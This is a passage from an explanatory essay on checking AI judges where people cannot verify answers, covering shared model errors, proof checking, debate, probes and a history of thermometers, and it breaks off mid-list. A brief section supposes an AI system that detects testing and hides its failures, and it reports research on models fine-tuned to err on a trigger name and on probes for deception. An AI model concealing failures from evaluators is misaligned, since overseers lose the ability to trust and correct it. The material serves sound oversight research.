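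The equations also have a second solution. Agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% fit judges that are 10%, 20% and 30% accurate just as well, because reversing every verdict leaves agreement unchanged. Researchers have to rule this solution out by assuming that the judges are usually right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), for instance, chooses the solution that matches the majority vote. This is reasonable on ordinary cases, but on cases humans cannot check, we are trying to find out whether the majority is reliable, so we cannot assume it.

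### Three judges with one misconception

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If three judges are each right on 80% of cases and make independent errors, all three are right on 51.2% of cases and all three are wrong on 0.8%. They are therefore unanimous on 52% of cases, and a unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time.

Now suppose a shared misconception makes all three judges wrong on 10% of cases. To keep their accuracy at 80%, each must be right on 88.9% of the other cases, where we still assume their errors are independent.

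| | Independent errors | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 80% | 80% |
| Cases with a unanimous verdict | 52% | 73% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are right | 98.5% | 86% |
| Agreement between any two judges | 68% | 82% |
| Accuracy estimated from agreement | 80% | 90% |

Someone who saw only the votes would prefer the second panel, although its unanimous verdicts are wrong about nine times as often. The formula overestimates each judge's accuracy by 10 percentage points because it counts agreement caused by the misconception as a sign of skill. Adding judges with the same misconception wouldn't help.

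With three judges, the problem can't be detected from the votes, because the full method has seven unknowns (the share of right outputs and two error rates per judge) and the votes provide only seven independent numbers to estimate them. With more judges, there are extra numbers that can be used to model some of the dependence, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does. But any such model requires an assumption about the form of the dependence. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption altogether, and gives a range of possible values instead of a single estimate. For example, if a panel is unanimous on every case and its errors can depend on each other in any way, the votes are consistent with the panel being always right or always wrong.

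### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on another, it was 42% compared with 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. But models from the same company or built on the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

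Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the same thing with a statistic called CAPA. It resembles kappa but corrects for accuracy, because two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions on average even if their errors are independent. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Across 130 models, CAPA rose with capability, even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

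They also had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Each judge's scores correlated strongly with how similar the models were to that judge (average r = 0.84). Much of this reflects accuracy, since a good model tends to resemble a good judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

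Several 2026 studies convert shared error into a number of "effective votes":

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent judges if ρ is 0, but as only 2.2 if ρ is 0.39, and adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 2.6.

The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority answer of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The Dawid–Skene method didn't solve the problem. It was right on 70.7% of cases in the main dataset, compared with 72.0% for a simple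 majority vote, and beat the majority vote by only 0.8 points on another dataset.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of weaker open models with panels of recent leading models at judging pairs of answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) did a similar calculation for judges that label online shopping data.

| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
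|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models were each 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They shared far fewer errors with the weaker open models. Adding those models to a panel of six leading ones roughly doubled the panel's effective number of independent votes, to 3.8. Yet the larger panel's majority was right on 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, because the added models were much less accurate.

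Averages over pairs of models can also hide mistakes that every model makes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all 15 were wrong on the same 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted only 0.11%.

Errors in the answer keys could account for some of these results. When a key is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Suppose two judges have independent errors on 5% of cases, and 4% of the labels are wrong. Each judge will appear to be wrong on 8.6% of cases, and their errors will appear correlated at about 0.40. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels at random barely changed the correlation for their ten open judges, but those judges made so many real errors that a few bad labels would hardly matter. Bad labels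 could affect the results for the three leading judges more. But on a second dataset, which covered safety, those three judges were only 71% accurate and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. A few bad labels can't explain that, though widespread disagreement about what counts as safe might.

Comparisons with people need similar care. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But the estimate uses the human majority as its reference, so a misconception that most people share counts as the truth. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier work typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same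 direction.

Even with these reservations, the evidence is too strong to assume that judges err independently. Developers can measure shared error with labelled cases, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using about 100 trusted labels. No such labels exist for cases that humans cannot check, and judges' errors could be more correlated there. Models learn from much of the same text, so they may well share its misconceptions about unsolved problems. Optimisation pressure can make shared error worse, as when judges from other model families accepted more of the wrong answers produced by Zhou's self-training.

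Disagreement among judges is still useful for finding cases to examine. In Kohli's main experiment, the panel's majority was right on 63.1% of cases when at least one judge dissented, compared with 90.9% when the verdict was unanimous. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students, using agreement to choose which judges were worth showing to experts. The comparison revealed one commercial judge that reported hallucinations no other judge found. DeShong and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the remaining judges are accurate, since judges can share a bias and no dental hygienist had yet graded the responses.

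### When judges agree and people do not

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, model judges agreed with each other but not with people. GPT-5.4 wrote legal assessments of 22 freedom-of-expression cases. Three senior law students and three model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) compared the assessments with the Court's reasoning and scored how comprehensive each step was from 1 to 5, or 0 if it was missing.

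The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle several raters and gives partial credit for close scores. Alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. Each judge's scores correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. The study concludes that the judges are consistent with "a shared model pattern rather than with human judgment".

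The students' low alpha makes that conclusion hard to establish. The study attributes the low alpha to the narrow range of their scores, mostly 4s and 5s. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but when nearly every score is high, chance alone would produce much of that agreement. Whatever the cause, the small differences between their scores are mostly noise, so no judge could correlate strongly with them.

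A standard formula from psychology gives a rough limit on how well a judge could match the students' average score. If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of one student's scores, the average of three students has a reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or 0.23. A judge that perfectly captured what the students' scores have in common would then correlate at about √0.23, or 0.48, with their average. Against that limit, GPT-5.5's 0.33 looks fairly good, while Claude's 0.16 still looks weak. With only 22 cases, all these figures are uncertain.

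The judges' higher alpha is also hard to interpret. Their scores may reflect real differences in quality that the students missed, or a shared preference that has little to do with legal reasoning. Part of the gap may come from missing steps, since each one scores 0 and agreement about which steps are missing can raise alpha considerably. When GPT-5.4 had no guidance on how to structure its reasoning, the judges marked the lawfulness step as missing in about 18% of assessments and the students in about 10%. On conciseness, the judges' alpha was only 0.08.

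The students and judges did agree on which of three prompts produced the most comprehensive assessments, so averages over many scores were more stable than individual scores. They disagreed about which step of the reasoning was weakest. The students gave their lowest scores to the final step, on whether a restriction on speech was necessary in a democratic society. With two of the three prompts, the judges gave theirs to the previous step, on whether the restriction had a legitimate aim.

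The study's qualitative comparison with the Court's judgments found that GPT-5.4 repeatedly missed the practical balancing needed in the final step. In a case about printouts sent to a Turkish prisoner, for example, it overlooked how hard it would be for staff to check large numbers of pages for hidden messages. This is some evidence that the students were right on that step, although the team that supervised them also provided the legal expertise for the comparison.

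## Evidence that does not rest on unaided human judgement

When human raters and model judges disagree about a case that people can't check unaided, more votes won't show who is right. Researchers can instead wait to see what happens, have a computer check a proof, build cases with known answers, give people better help, or examine the judge's internals for signs of what it has computed.

### Waiting for the outcome

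An expert may be unable to judge a forecast today that anyone could check in a year. Researchers can record a model judge's verdicts on such forecasts now and compare them with events later, much as people trust a chess program because it wins games. Events that happen after the judge's training can't be in its training data.

The most useful cases are those where the judge and human raters disagree before the outcome is known. If the judge is right in most of these disagreements, it has picked up something the raters missed. Researchers have to choose the cases in advance, because if they search afterwards for outcomes that surprised people, they will mostly find reasonable forecasts that were unlucky, such as a 10% chance given to an event that then happened.

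Luck also makes outcomes a slow source of evidence. Suppose a good judge picks the better of two investments 55% of the time. Distinguishing it from a coin flip takes about 780 independent outcomes at the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). But investments in the same market rise and fall together, so a thousand trades may contain far fewer than a thousand independent outcomes.

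*ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) studied what developers can learn about a judge while they wait. Four models each made 250 simulated cryptocurrency trading decisions from an hour of prices and explained every decision. Three model judges then scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The average kappa between pairs of judges, weighted to give partial credit for close scores, was 0.72. Before collecting data, the researchers had set 0.4 as the minimum for publishing a ranking.

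In further checks of that ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with every judge, but the order of the other three models depended on the judge. The judges also had low agreement (kappa = 0.20) on one criterion, whether the explanation took account of limits such as available cash.

Chang and colleagues didn't compare the scores with investment returns and don't claim to measure investment skill. They point out that a sound long-term idea can look wrong for two quarters, and that human experts have to wait for the outcome too. Most of the decisions used historical prices, so a noisy comparison with short-term returns was presumably possible. A developer can use the study to avoid publishing an unstable ranking, but it doesn't show whether highly rated explanations tend to accompany good trades.

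Outcomes can be used to check a judge's verdicts on forecasts, business plans, engineering designs and predictions about experiments, as long as the results arrive in time to be useful. A judge with an excellent record on next month's events may still be poor at assessing claims about the next twenty years. Some outcomes are never observed because people act on the verdict. If a judge warns that a bridge design will fail and the engineers change it, nobody learns whether the original would have stood.

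### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof can run to hundreds of pages even though each step is simple. In a formal language such as Lean, an author writes out every step in full. A small program called the kernel then checks each step and accepts it only if one of its fixed rules allows it. For example, one rule allows "B" once the proof has established both "A" and "if A then B".

The kernel needs no mathematical insight to check a proof, wherever the proof came from. Even if a model finds a proof through guesswork and unreliable shortcuts, the kernel will reject any step that doesn't follow. People therefore have to trust only the kernel, which is short enough for experts to read in full. Programmers have also written independent checkers that can recheck the same proof.

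In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They covered 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a machine-checkable version in Lean.

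OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. The company also revised fourteen others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the problem, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean version.

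Human checking is slow by comparison. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification.

Letting a model judge fill the gap would be risky, because wrong attempts can greatly outnumber right ones. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and that a judge accepts 95% of the right proofs and only 3% of the wrong ones. The judge would pass 285 right proofs and 111 wrong ones, so 28% of the proofs it passed would be wrong, whereas a proof checker would reject all 111 wrong proofs.

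The mathematician Melissa Lee used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge one of the headline results, and it labelled the result a serious hallucination, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. That verdict is weak evidence. Most experts would be sceptical of an unreviewed proof about a famous problem, so a judge that predicts their approval might reject the proof whether or not it is correct.

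If Lean accepts a proof, we have good reason to believe that the theorem is true, regardless of any model judge's verdict. We can use the check to evaluate a judge only if the judge graded the proof beforehand, and even then the judge's record on checked proofs may not carry over to other proofs. The results that already have Lean versions may come disproportionately from fields where Lean's library of definitions is well developed, and a judge could be better or worse in those fields than elsewhere.

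A person also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. For example, if a theorem is about objects with two properties, and a mistake in the definitions means that no object can have both, the theorem is vacuously true and the kernel will accept a trivial proof. Checking the statement is usually much easier than reading the proof, because the statement is far shorter, though the definitions it depends on can be long.

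The same limit applied to ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company's model formalised every argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Every formal step was therefore present, but that doesn't show that the formal theorems are the ones mathematicians had wanted to prove.

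Machines can also check some claims about software and parts of other work. Chang and colleagues rewrote their criterion about trading limits so that a top score required explicit arithmetic on cash, positions and borrowing. When GPT-5.5 rescored 120 explanations under the new wording, Qwen replaced Claude in first place. A program could do that arithmetic without any judge, but it couldn't determine whether a trade within the limits was wise. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, makes the same distinction for science in general. Passing a check supports the claim that a candidate meets the stated formal conditions, but broader claims about the world need other evidence. Lean also can't establish that a theorem is new or important.

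Another drawback of testing judges on verified proofs is that the proofs are all correct, so a judge that accepted every manuscript would get a perfect score. To find out how often a judge accepts wrong proofs, researchers need proofs with known mistakes. A failed attempt to formalise a proof doesn't show that the proof is wrong, because the person or model may have given up.

### Faults that researchers plant

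Planting a mistake is much easier than finding one. Someone can change a sign on page 40 of a proof in a few seconds, and a reader who doesn't know where to look might need days to notice. By planting mistakes, researchers can therefore create cases where they know the answer but raters have little hope of checking it.

Raters must usually approve the altered version for such a case to help distinguish a judge that tracks the truth from one that predicts approval. Researchers should therefore test the case on actual raters first.

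A formally verified proof is a good starting point because the researchers can be confident that the only mistake is the one they added. They still have to check that the mistake matters, since a wrong sign in a line that the rest of the proof never uses does not affect the conclusion.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built 210 short answers to science questions from known parts. Each answer had a checklist of ten claims that a full answer should contain, and included a random selection of them. Zhu replaced many of the missing claims with sentences of similar length on the same topic that made a different point. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each claim on the checklist was present.

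In the 180 answers with usable verdicts, Haiku rejected 0.1% of the claims that were present and accepted 10.4% of those that were missing (plausible range 5.5% to 15.5%). The overall error rate, which was under 5%, hides how one-sided the errors were. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 mistakes. An earlier version of the test was so easy that judges from the same family matched the true scores almost perfectly, and a developer who had stopped there would have thought there was nothing to fix.

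The main worry about planted faults is that they may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own. In one example, Chang and colleagues added 50 long, confident explanations with wrong reasoning and 50 correct ones of at most 60 words. The judges gave the wrong explanations an average of 1.44 out of 5 and the short, correct ones only 1.54, while the ordinary explanations averaged 4.35.

Chang and colleagues conclude that the judges heavily penalise explanations below about 60 words, although they acknowledge that they can't fully separate style from missing content. However, they also found that 84% of Gemini's 250 ordinary explanations were under 60 words, yet Gemini's average score was within 0.03 points of GPT-5.5's and Qwen's. Given the overall average, all three must have averaged above 4. Length is therefore unlikely to be what lowered the planted explanations' scores, and something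 else about them, perhaps their abrupt style, seems to be the cause. A developer who relied only on the planted cases would expect these judges to mark down almost any brief explanation, which they evidently don't.

Planted faults can also be too easy to spot. If someone changes one line of a correct proof, the next line may no longer follow from it. Zhou and colleagues found that strong models' own mistakes often lack this giveaway. Researchers could imitate such mistakes by planting a fault early in a proof and having a model rewrite everything after it.

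Natural mistakes that someone has already found avoid the problem of resemblance. OpenAI promised to keep earlier versions of corrected manuscripts public, so the sign error and some of the other repaired mistakes could become test cases. But there are only a few, and they may appear in future judges' training data. Mistakes that nobody has found may also be of a different kind.

Researchers can also use hard problems whose answers they have kept to themselves. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, consists of ten research problems that their authors had already solved, including at least a couple that had been open for years. These are natural hard cases, but having one proof doesn't make it easy to grade another, because a model may take a different route that someone then has to check from the beginning. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness is hard to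 establish without expert review.

### People with a model's help

People can check more when they have help, and Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to measure how much more in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The test works as follows:

1. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts.
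2. Non-experts work on the task with the model's help and without access to the experts.
3. The experts' answers show how often the non-experts were right.
4. Researchers compare this result with the scores of the model alone and the non-experts alone.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic asked participants to answer specialist multiple-choice questions and questions about long texts that they had too little time to read. Participants could chat with a model that was often wrong, yet they did substantially better than either the model alone or unaided people.

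A developer can validate a judge against raters who have had assistance instead of ordinary raters. The most important cases are those where assistance changed the raters' minds and experts confirm that the new answer is right, because a judge that predicts what unaided raters would approve of would get these cases wrong.

If the judge assists the raters, it may persuade them to accept its mistakes. Suppose the judge is wrong on 10% of cases, and the raters adopt half of its mistakes but are right about everything else. Judge and raters would then agree on 95% of cases, and the judge's error rate would appear to be 5%, half its true value. Using another developer's model as the assistant reduces this danger, though models from different developers also share many errors.

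Sandwiching shows how well a method of assisting people works on tasks that experts can grade. The method may still help on harder tasks, but nobody can measure by how much. A more capable assistant may also be better at persuading people of false claims.

### Debate before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to assist a judge. Two strong models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker model or a person decides which side won. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

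A debate can reduce a dispute to something that a person judging it can check, even if they know less than the debaters. Suppose a defender presents an argument with 1,024 steps and a critic believes it contains a mistake. The defender states what the argument has established by the halfway point, and the critic says which half contains the mistake. They then repeat this with that half. After ten rounds, they are arguing over a single step, which the person judging may be able to check even if they could not follow the whole argument.

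The early experiments used an easier version of the problem, in which the debaters could read a long story and the person or model judging them could not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues found that people chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% after talking to a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% when people judged, and from 48% to 76% when a weaker model did. Optimising the debaters to be more persuasive also improved accuracy.

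These gains depend partly on the setup. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. This gave the human judges some evidence that didn't depend on trusting either debater. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate again helped when the weaker model lacked access to a text. When the weaker and stronger models had the same information and differed only in ability, debate had mixed results compared with asking the weaker model directly. Most of the hardest cases for a model judge involve this kind of gap in ability.

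Debate also faces a theoretical difficulty, because a dishonest debater can present a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but can't say which half to examine, so the halving procedure fails. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes new rules and proves that, under certain assumptions about the stability of the arguments, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. It is not yet known whether real arguments meet those assumptions.

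Debate can help validate a judge where a dispute reduces to steps, quotations or calculations that people can check. A judge that predicts approval will do badly on arguments that raters would approve at first but reject after hearing the critic. But if both debaters share a misconception with the judge, neither will object to it.

### Looking inside the judge

A judge may represent the right answer internally even when its verdict is wrong. Researchers can look for this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. They train the probe on statements known to be true or false and then apply it to new ones. The probe has much the same purpose as the reporter in the story of the diamond and the vault.

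In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to test this idea. Each model was trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In one set of arithmetic questions, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Bob stands in for a judge that has learned to reproduce its raters' errors.

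The hardest test had three parts:

1. The researchers trained a probe only on Alice's easy questions, where they could trust the answers.
2. They applied it to hard questions with Bob's name in the prompt, where the model's own answers were systematically wrong.
3. They measured how often the probe gave a true statement a higher score than a false one.

A probe trained to follow Bob's errors succeeded 53% of the time, and a probe trained with the correct answers to Alice's hard questions succeeded 87% of the time. The best method tested reached 79%, which closes about three quarters of the gap between the two probes. When training was not restricted to easy questions, the best method closed 89%.

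These results are encouraging because the probe found the truth on questions harder than any in its training, in a setting where the model's output was wrong. But a score of 79% means the probe ranked a false statement above a true one about a fifth of the time. Probes in the middle layers tended to follow the truth, while some in the later layers followed the output the model was about to produce.

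That difference is a version of the original problem. On Alice's questions, the truth and the model's answer are the same, so a probe trained on those questions could have learned to detect either one. Mallen and colleagues could test which it was because they had built Bob's errors themselves. Someone who probes a real judge on cases that nobody can check can't run that test. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) raises the related concern that probes trained on a few datasets may learn peculiarities of those datasets instead of truthfulness.

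The quirky models may also have been unusually easy to probe. They had learned the right answers in their original training, and light fine-tuning then added Bob's mistakes. The best method closed 76% of the gap after this lighter fine-tuning, but 69% when the researchers changed all of the same models' weights instead of a small part. A judge that learned to predict approval over long training might not keep a separate representation of the truth that a probe could find.

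Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model processes a question differently from trusted easy questions. Their method could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's in about 95% of comparisons, without training on any examples of Bob's behaviour. It could expose a judge that tracks the truth on easy cases and does something else on hard ones. But a judge that always predicts what people would approve of does the same thing on easy and hard cases, so there may be nothing unusual to detect.

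Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested probes on a larger model in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses when set to flag only 1% of ordinary chat responses, but they considered its performance too weak for a robust defence. A deception probe also wouldn't detect a judge's honest mistakes.

Probes could in principle work on cases that no person can check, but only if the judge itself has worked out the answer. For now, a probe is most useful as a second opinion. Even an inaccurate probe can help if it makes different mistakes from the judge and the raters, because its disagreements with them then point to cases worth examining.

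### Extending trust in small steps

A developer might hope to extend trust to harder cases gradually. People validate a first judge on cases they can check. That judge then labels slightly harder cases, which the developer uses to validate a second judge, and so on. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed a related scheme for training in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), in which people use the current model's help to supervise its successor.

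The risks at each step add up quickly. If each step preserves reliability with probability 0.95, and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten steps succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The table shows how this chance depends on the probability for each step.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that 10 succeed | Chance that 50 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
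| 99.5% | 95% | 78% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The steps may well not be independent. Suppose each of ten steps has a 5% risk of failure. If one cause would make them all fail or all succeed, the chance that all ten succeed could be as high as 95%. That might happen if the only doubt were whether the judges had learned a general method. If no more than one step could ever fail, the chance would be 50%. So the overall figure could be anywhere from 50% to 95% even if the 5% risk per step is accurate, and a developer would struggle to measure that risk on cases nobody can check.

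A failed step may also go unnoticed. If the fourth judge has learned a mistake, the fifth can pass its validation by making the same mistake, and agreement will look excellent from then on. Judges can also drift gradually from the first one. Suppose every case has two possible verdicts, and each judge differs from the previous one on a random 2% of cases. After ten steps, the last judge agrees with the first on only about 83% of cases, although every validation showed 98% agreement.

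Evidence from outside the chain would make each step much safer. At each level of difficulty, the developer could add verified proofs, resolved forecasts or planted faults that don't depend on the previous judge. Suppose these checks catch 80% of failures and the developer repairs every failure they catch. The risk per step then falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that ten steps all succeed rises from 60% to 90%. If the checks catch 90% of failures, that chance rises to 95%. The checks have to cover the kinds of mistake that matter, since a judge that is excellent on proofs may be poor on research plans of the same difficulty.

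Smaller steps help only if the risk per step falls faster than the size of the step. Replacing ten steps at 5% risk with twenty at 2.5% leaves the chance that no step fails at about 60%. With twenty steps at 1.25%, it would be about 78%. Very small steps could be safer than this if a judge's ability changes gradually, though that ability may level off on hard problems, as it did in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues.

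Engels, Baek and colleagues studied a similar chain in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. They fitted curves to the results of four games and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed with the best number of steps. For a system 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, the estimated chance of success was 52% in debate and 9% to 14% in the other three games. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage would expect to score about 91% of the points. These estimates depend on the games and the fitted curves, so they don't apply to model judges in general, but they give little support to the idea that dividing a large gap into small steps makes oversight safe.

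### Cases that none of this reaches

Some questions have answers that none of these sources can supply. A laboratory that funds one of two projects never learns what the other would have produced. If it makes many similar choices, it could decide some at random and learn whether a judge's advice helps on average, but it can't do this for a single large decision. A prediction that a new theory will still seem important in fifty years can eventually be checked, but too late to validate today's judge.

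Long arguments about history, policy or strategy pose a different difficulty because experts disagree about how much weight each consideration deserves. Researchers can plant a false date or an invalid inference and see whether the judge notices, but they can't easily plant a wrong weighting. A debate may bring out the considerations, and a judge may represent its view of them internally, but neither the debate nor the representation provides an independent standard for checking that view.

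The hardest cases are those where a capable system has reason to conceal a failure. Suppose a developer asks a judge whether a plan will keep a new AI system safe. If the system can detect when it is being tested, planted faults may not reveal how it behaves at other times. If the plan fails irreversibly, the outcome arrives too late to correct the judge. A formal proof could cover part of the software, but people would still have to decide whether it proves the property that matters.

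## How other fields replaced a reference standard with a better one

Scientists and doctors have often accepted a new instrument because it matched an old standard, and later used that instrument to correct the standard. To do so, they needed a reason besides agreement to trust the new instrument where the two differed. People who validate a model judge by its agreement with them would need such a reason too before concluding that it is more accurate than they are, because their test counts every disagreement as the judge's mistake.

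### From touch to thermometers

People could tell hot from cold before there were thermometers, and they first trusted thermometers because the readings rose when things felt hotter. Now we trust the reading over what we feel. The philosopher Hasok Chang (not the Chang cited for *ValueBlindBench*) traces this change in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

A simple experiment shows how a thermometer can correct touch, the sense that first supported it. Someone holds one hand in cold water and the other in hot water for a minute, then puts both in a bowl of lukewarm water. The water feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second, while a thermometer gives the same reading on both sides of the bowl. If the water has only one temperature, at least one hand must be misleading, so touch fails a consistency check that the thermometer passes. The two agree in most other situations, so trusting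 the thermometer here doesn't mean discarding everything people had learned from touch.

Different kinds of thermometer also gave conflicting readings. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, compares three that all read 0°C in freezing water and 100°C in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50°C, the alcohol one reads 44°C and the water one reads 26°C. To find out which liquid expands evenly, a scientist would need to know the true temperatures, but could measure them only with a thermometer already known to be trustworthy.

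The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this circularity in 1772 by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and calculating what the temperature should be. Mercury thermometers gave the readings closest to his calculations. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. The chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption, so the test couldn't settle the matter for anyone who accepted Dalton's theory.

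In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test. He required thermometers of the same type to agree under the same conditions, since two that disagree can't both be giving the true temperature. He called this requirement "comparability" and checked it by varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the type of glass or the density of the air inside, and comparing the readings.

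| Thermometers compared | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| Mercury in two kinds of glass | 6.5°C, near 350°C |
| Air at two densities | 0.3°C, near 340°C |
| Air and a different gas | 3.0°C, near 320°C |

This was good evidence against using mercury at high temperatures, but it couldn't prove that air thermometers were accurate. The air in all of them might have expanded unevenly in the same way, just as a model judge can be consistent but wrong. Granados Mateo notes in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that scientists never had final proof and eventually had to decide that the results were consistent enough to build on.

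Regnault's air thermometer had a mercury thermometer inside it, which he used to correct for the air in the thin connecting tubes. The tubes held so little air that a small error in the mercury reading would hardly change the final result, so he could keep using the old standard for this correction despite its faults.

Barwich and Chang, in *Sensory Measurements*, describe the longer sequence:

1. By the late eighteenth century, scientists commonly trusted mercury thermometers without a full justification, and used them to collect data about heat.
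2. Those data and new theories persuaded them that gases follow temperature more closely, so they used gas thermometers to correct mercury ones.
3. Research on gases led to the theory of thermodynamics, which William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used around 1850 to define absolute temperature.
4. Scientists then regarded gas thermometers as only approximately right.

Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". Each stage starts from the existing standard, but the results can show that the standard was partly wrong. Gas thermometers gained authority over mercury thermometers through theory and Regnault's comparisons, not by agreeing more closely with mercury readings.

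### Beyond the old thermometer's range

The explorer Johann Gmelin had earlier been misled by a mercury thermometer. In Siberia between 1733 and 1743, he recorded a temperature of −120°F and wrote that his thermometer was "not subject to the same deception as the senses", but the mercury had frozen. He had good reason to trust the thermometer at ordinary temperatures, but he could not infer from its record there how it would behave in extreme cold.

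It took about a century to correct the mistake and measure the freezing point well. According to the NYU notes, it happened in three steps:

1. In 1759–60 Joseph Adam Braun saw mercury freeze in a mixture of snow and nitric acid.
2. In 1781–82 Thomas Hutchins put a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury and cooled it until the outer mercury froze. This gave a freezing point of about −40°F.
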